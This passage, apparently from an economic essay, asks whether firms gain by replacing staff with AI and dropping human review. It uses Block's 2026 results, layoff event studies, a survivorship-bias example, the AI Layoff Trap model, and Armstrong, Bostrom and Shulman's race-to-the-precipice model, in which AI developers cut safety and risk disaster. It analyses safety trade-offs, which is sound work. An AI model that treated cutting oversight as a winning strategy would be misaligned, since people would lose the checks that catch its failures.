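Block has done well since then. In the third quarter of 2026, its gross profit rose 22% to $3.24 billion and its adjusted operating income nearly doubled to $923 million. Spending on product development fell 11% because of the job cuts, according to International Business Times' *Block Shares Jump on ASX After Third-Quarter Beat*. But most of the improvement in operating income came from growth in gross profit. *Gewinn fast verdoppelt* (2026) reports that gross profit was about $580 million higher than a year earlier, while adjusted operating costs also rose, by about 6%. Costs would probably have risen faster without the cuts.

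Much of the growth came from lending, which carries its own risk. CNA's *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026) reports that Block's losses on loans and transactions rose 66% to $602 million.

Block's shares closed at $76 on November 3, 2026, just before the company published these results, and rose about 6% that evening (The Block, *Block Inc. shares rise 6% after-hours as it raises full-year profit forecast*, 2026). A year earlier, they had closed at $70.93 before results that disappointed investors (*Block-Aktie stürzt nach Q3-Zahlen ab*). The 7% rise over the year is much smaller than February's jump, so the shares must have fallen at other times.

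Investors have reacted less favorably to other companies. Clifford (2025), in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*, describes an analysis similar to an event study, which measures how share prices move around a particular kind of announcement. Goldman Sachs analysts found that shares fell by an average of 2% when companies gave a benign reason for layoffs, such as automation. The analysts suspected that investors didn't believe the companies, whose debt and interest costs had been growing faster, and profits more slowly, than those of similar firms. Clifford doesn't give the number of companies or a margin of error, and automation is a broader category than AI.

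CNBC followed 23 large American companies that had linked layoffs to AI. By May 15, 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). Those 13 had fallen by about 25% on average, and Nike by about 35%. The count is weak evidence that the layoffs hurt share prices, since 23 coin flips would produce 13 or more tails about a third of the time. To judge the layoffs, one would also have to compare these shares with those of similar companies over the same months.

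Companies can also exaggerate how bold they are. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) compares two groups of Chinese companies before and after the release of ChatGPT. One group had a history of talking a lot about AI while investing little in it. After the release, these companies talked about AI even more and invested in it even less, relative to others in their industries. A rival that believed such talk and tried to match it would delegate more to AI than the company it was copying.

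The best reply to the argument from belief is that financial results eventually correct false beliefs, though the correction can be slow. Goldman's investors were already skeptical in 2025, and Klarna's shares have fallen about two thirds below their offer price despite the company's claims about AI.

Investors also react to job cuts because companies announce them, but companies rarely announce that they have stopped reviewing their AI's work. Investors may therefore encourage firms to replace staff, but they have little opportunity to reward firms directly for dropping checks.

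### A few large winners

Boldness can also look successful if it produces a few very large winners and many losers. Imagine an industry of 200 firms, each of size 1, half of them bold and half cautious.

| Firms | Size of each after some years | Combined size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bold firms that succeed | 10 | 50 |
| 95 bold firms that fail | 0.4 | 38 |
| 100 cautious firms | 1 | 100 |

The average bold firm ends at 0.88, so boldness loses money. Yet the five largest firms are all bold, and they hold about 27% of the market. Anyone who studied only these firms would conclude that boldness made them successful. The Stanford study of 51 successful AI projects could mislead readers in the same way.

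Selection alone would not spread boldness through this industry. Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes in a population. Applied to firms, it is

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here *z* is 1 for a bold firm and 0 for a cautious one, *w* is how much a firm grows, and $\bar w$ is average growth. The first term measures whether bold firms grow more than cautious ones, and the second measures the effect of firms changing their strategy. In the example, the covariance is −0.03 and average growth is 0.94. If no firm changes its strategy, the bold firms' share of the market falls from 50% to about 47%.

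Imitation can reverse this. If seven of the 100 cautious firms read about the winners and become bold, bold firms will hold more than half of the market again. Boldness then spreads through the industry even though it loses money on average.

A manager who also counts the failures has no reason to copy the winners. The cautious firms in the example have not lost any business, and their share of the market has risen from 50% to 53%. Even an investor who owned shares in every bold firm would have done better with the cautious ones. But an executive whose stock options pay out only if her company grows might still choose boldness. Her options earn her nothing if the company is cautious, so she may prefer a 5% chance of a very large payout, especially since shareholders bear most of the loss if the bold choice fails.

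The surveys only partly match this example. About 6% of McKinsey's respondents worked for companies that were earning a lot from AI, so the gains seem to go to a small minority. But most of the other companies reported little effect rather than heavy losses. The result also depends on how large the winners grow. If the five winners grew to more than 12.4 instead of 10, perhaps because their size let them undercut smaller rivals, boldness would pay on average.

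### Savings now, costs later or elsewhere

If the payroll vendor dismisses its reviewers, the saving appears in its next quarterly accounts, while the leak they would have prevented may be years away. Suppose its chief executive stays for three years and receives a bonus based on annual profit. If dropping review adds 2 percentage points to the annual risk of a leak, there is a 94% chance that she leaves before it causes one. She therefore profits from dropping review even if the vendor bears all the harm and loses money on average.

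Block's accounts show how large a delayed cost can be. In October 2026 it reached a preliminary settlement with the US Justice Department over an allegation that its anti-money-laundering controls were ineffective. *Gewinn fast verdoppelt* reports that Block has set aside $764 million for the case, more than four fifths of its adjusted operating income in its record third quarter. Such cases usually take longer than the eight months between the layoffs and the settlement, so the alleged failures probably predate the layoffs, and nothing links them to AI. But anyone who saved money on those controls may have received their bonus long before Block had to bear this cost.

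Shareholders can reduce this problem by paying bonuses over several years and reclaiming them after a failure. Insurers can charge firms with weak controls higher premiums, which turns a distant risk into a cost this year. Neither remedy works if the harm falls on outsiders who can't make the firm pay.

*The AI Layoff Trap* works out how far costs that fall on others can drive a race to replace workers. Each of *N* identical firms saves *s* by automating a task, but the displaced worker's lost spending costs the industry $\ell$ in sales, of which the firm bears only $\ell/N$. If *k* measures how quickly tasks become harder to automate, the share each firm automates and the share that would be best for all the firms together are

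$$\alpha_{\text{race}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{joint}} = \frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half of their income on the industry's product, and displaced workers replace 30% of their lost income. Replacing a worker therefore saves a firm 70% of the wage and reduces the industry's sales by 35% of the wage. When there are very many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for them jointly.

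With these numbers in the model's profit equation, firms' savings exactly equal their lost sales plus the cost of integrating the AI, as long as they stop short of full automation. Every firm therefore earns the same profit as before anyone automated. But none can safely stop, because a firm that kept its workers would pay their wages while its rivals' layoffs still reduced its sales.

More capable AI makes this worse in the model. Each firm expects to take market share by automating more than its rivals, but when they all do, the gains cancel out.

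The model fits an entire economy better than a single industry. The payroll vendor's former engineers spent nowhere near half of their income on payroll software, so their dismissal barely affects the vendor's sales or its rivals'. Even across the economy, the lost spending is probably small so far, since more than 90% of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported that AI had not affected employment.

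### When a better model changes the result

A deployment that loses money this year may make money with next year's AI. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. Suppose trying the agent and checking its work costs $60 per project. A client who would otherwise pay a freelancer the average price of $632.60 would have lost about $44 per attempt in October 2025 and gained about $40 nine months later.

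A manager who expects AI models to improve has a reason to start early, even at a loss, so that the company already knows how to delegate when a better model arrives. On this view, most of the evidence from trials and surveys is already out of date. This is a serious argument, but a rival that waits can buy the same model the day it comes out, and some of what the early company learned will be about faults the new model no longer has.

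A better AI can make delegation profitable without making it profitable to remove the checks. In the payroll example, suppose an improvement cuts the added risk of a leak to a quarter of its earlier level, with or without spot checks. A vendor that bears all the harm would then gain $60,000 a year by dropping review, where before it would have lost $90,000. But it would gain $87,500 if it kept spot checks. The added risk would have to fall by more than 93% before dropping every check became the most profitable choice.

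Repeating the same experiment with each new generation of AI would give the clearest evidence of such a change. Researchers would randomly assign whether a person reviews the AI's work before release, then measure the value of the work after subtracting the cost of review, repairs and failures. If reviewed work was worth more than unreviewed work with one generation and less with the next, the effect of skipping review would have switched from negative to positive. In less than a year, AI went from slowing METR's returning developers down to apparently saving them time, but that was a change in the value of using AI, not of leaving its work unreviewed.

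Firms could also check their own records for evidence that human review has stopped paying. A company can log every time a reviewer overrules the AI and later check whether the reviewer was right. The evidence would be reviewers causing more loss than they prevent, even after the company gives extra weight to the most expensive mistakes. Another sign would be insurers charging the same premium with or without human review, since insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk. More code or higher revenue per employee would not be enough evidence, because both can rise while the cost of failures is still building up.

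### A model of a race to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, though they suggest that the model also fits other technology races in which the first to finish has a large advantage. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Its score is

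$$c - s$$

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 no matter who causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

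The risk depends on how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If *μ* is 10, skill usually decides the race, but if *μ* is 2, recklessness can outweigh a large difference in skill. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 2 | Five teams, *μ* = 2 | Two teams, *μ* = 10 | Five teams, *μ* = 10 |
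|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding more teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

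Knowing teams' capabilities also increases the danger, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but the smaller its lead, the less safety it chooses. At an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Teams that don't know any team's capability can't tell when a rival is close behind. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. If it falls to 0.5, the risk for five teams with full information and a *μ* of 2 drops from 67% to 45%.

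Some of the model's assumptions fit ordinary business poorly. In the model, only one team can win, but Klarna and Affirm have both survived with similar revenue. A disaster is also equally bad for every team in the model, whereas Cruise's accident left Waymo with one fewer competitor.

The business evidence casts further doubt on the assumption that cutting safety always improves a team's score. Ford brought back experienced engineers because its AI quality tools were not good enough without them, and METR's developers rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions. In both cases, human checks helped make the product good. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the model, similarly objected that teams may need some safety to be effective at all.

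A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose each unit of safety still costs a team one point, but earns back *g* points by preventing failures that would have slowed it down. The score becomes

$$c - (1-g)s$$

If *g* is 1 or more, no team gains by cutting safety and the race disappears. If *g* is 0.8, the teams behave as they would in the original model with *μ* five times as large. For five teams that know one another's capabilities, this is equivalent to raising *μ* from 2 to 10, which reduces the risk of disaster from 67% to 22%.

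*g* probably varies widely between industries. It should be high where faults surface quickly and customers can leave. It may be close to zero at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where human review decreased and output rose, but managers saw no increase in faults.
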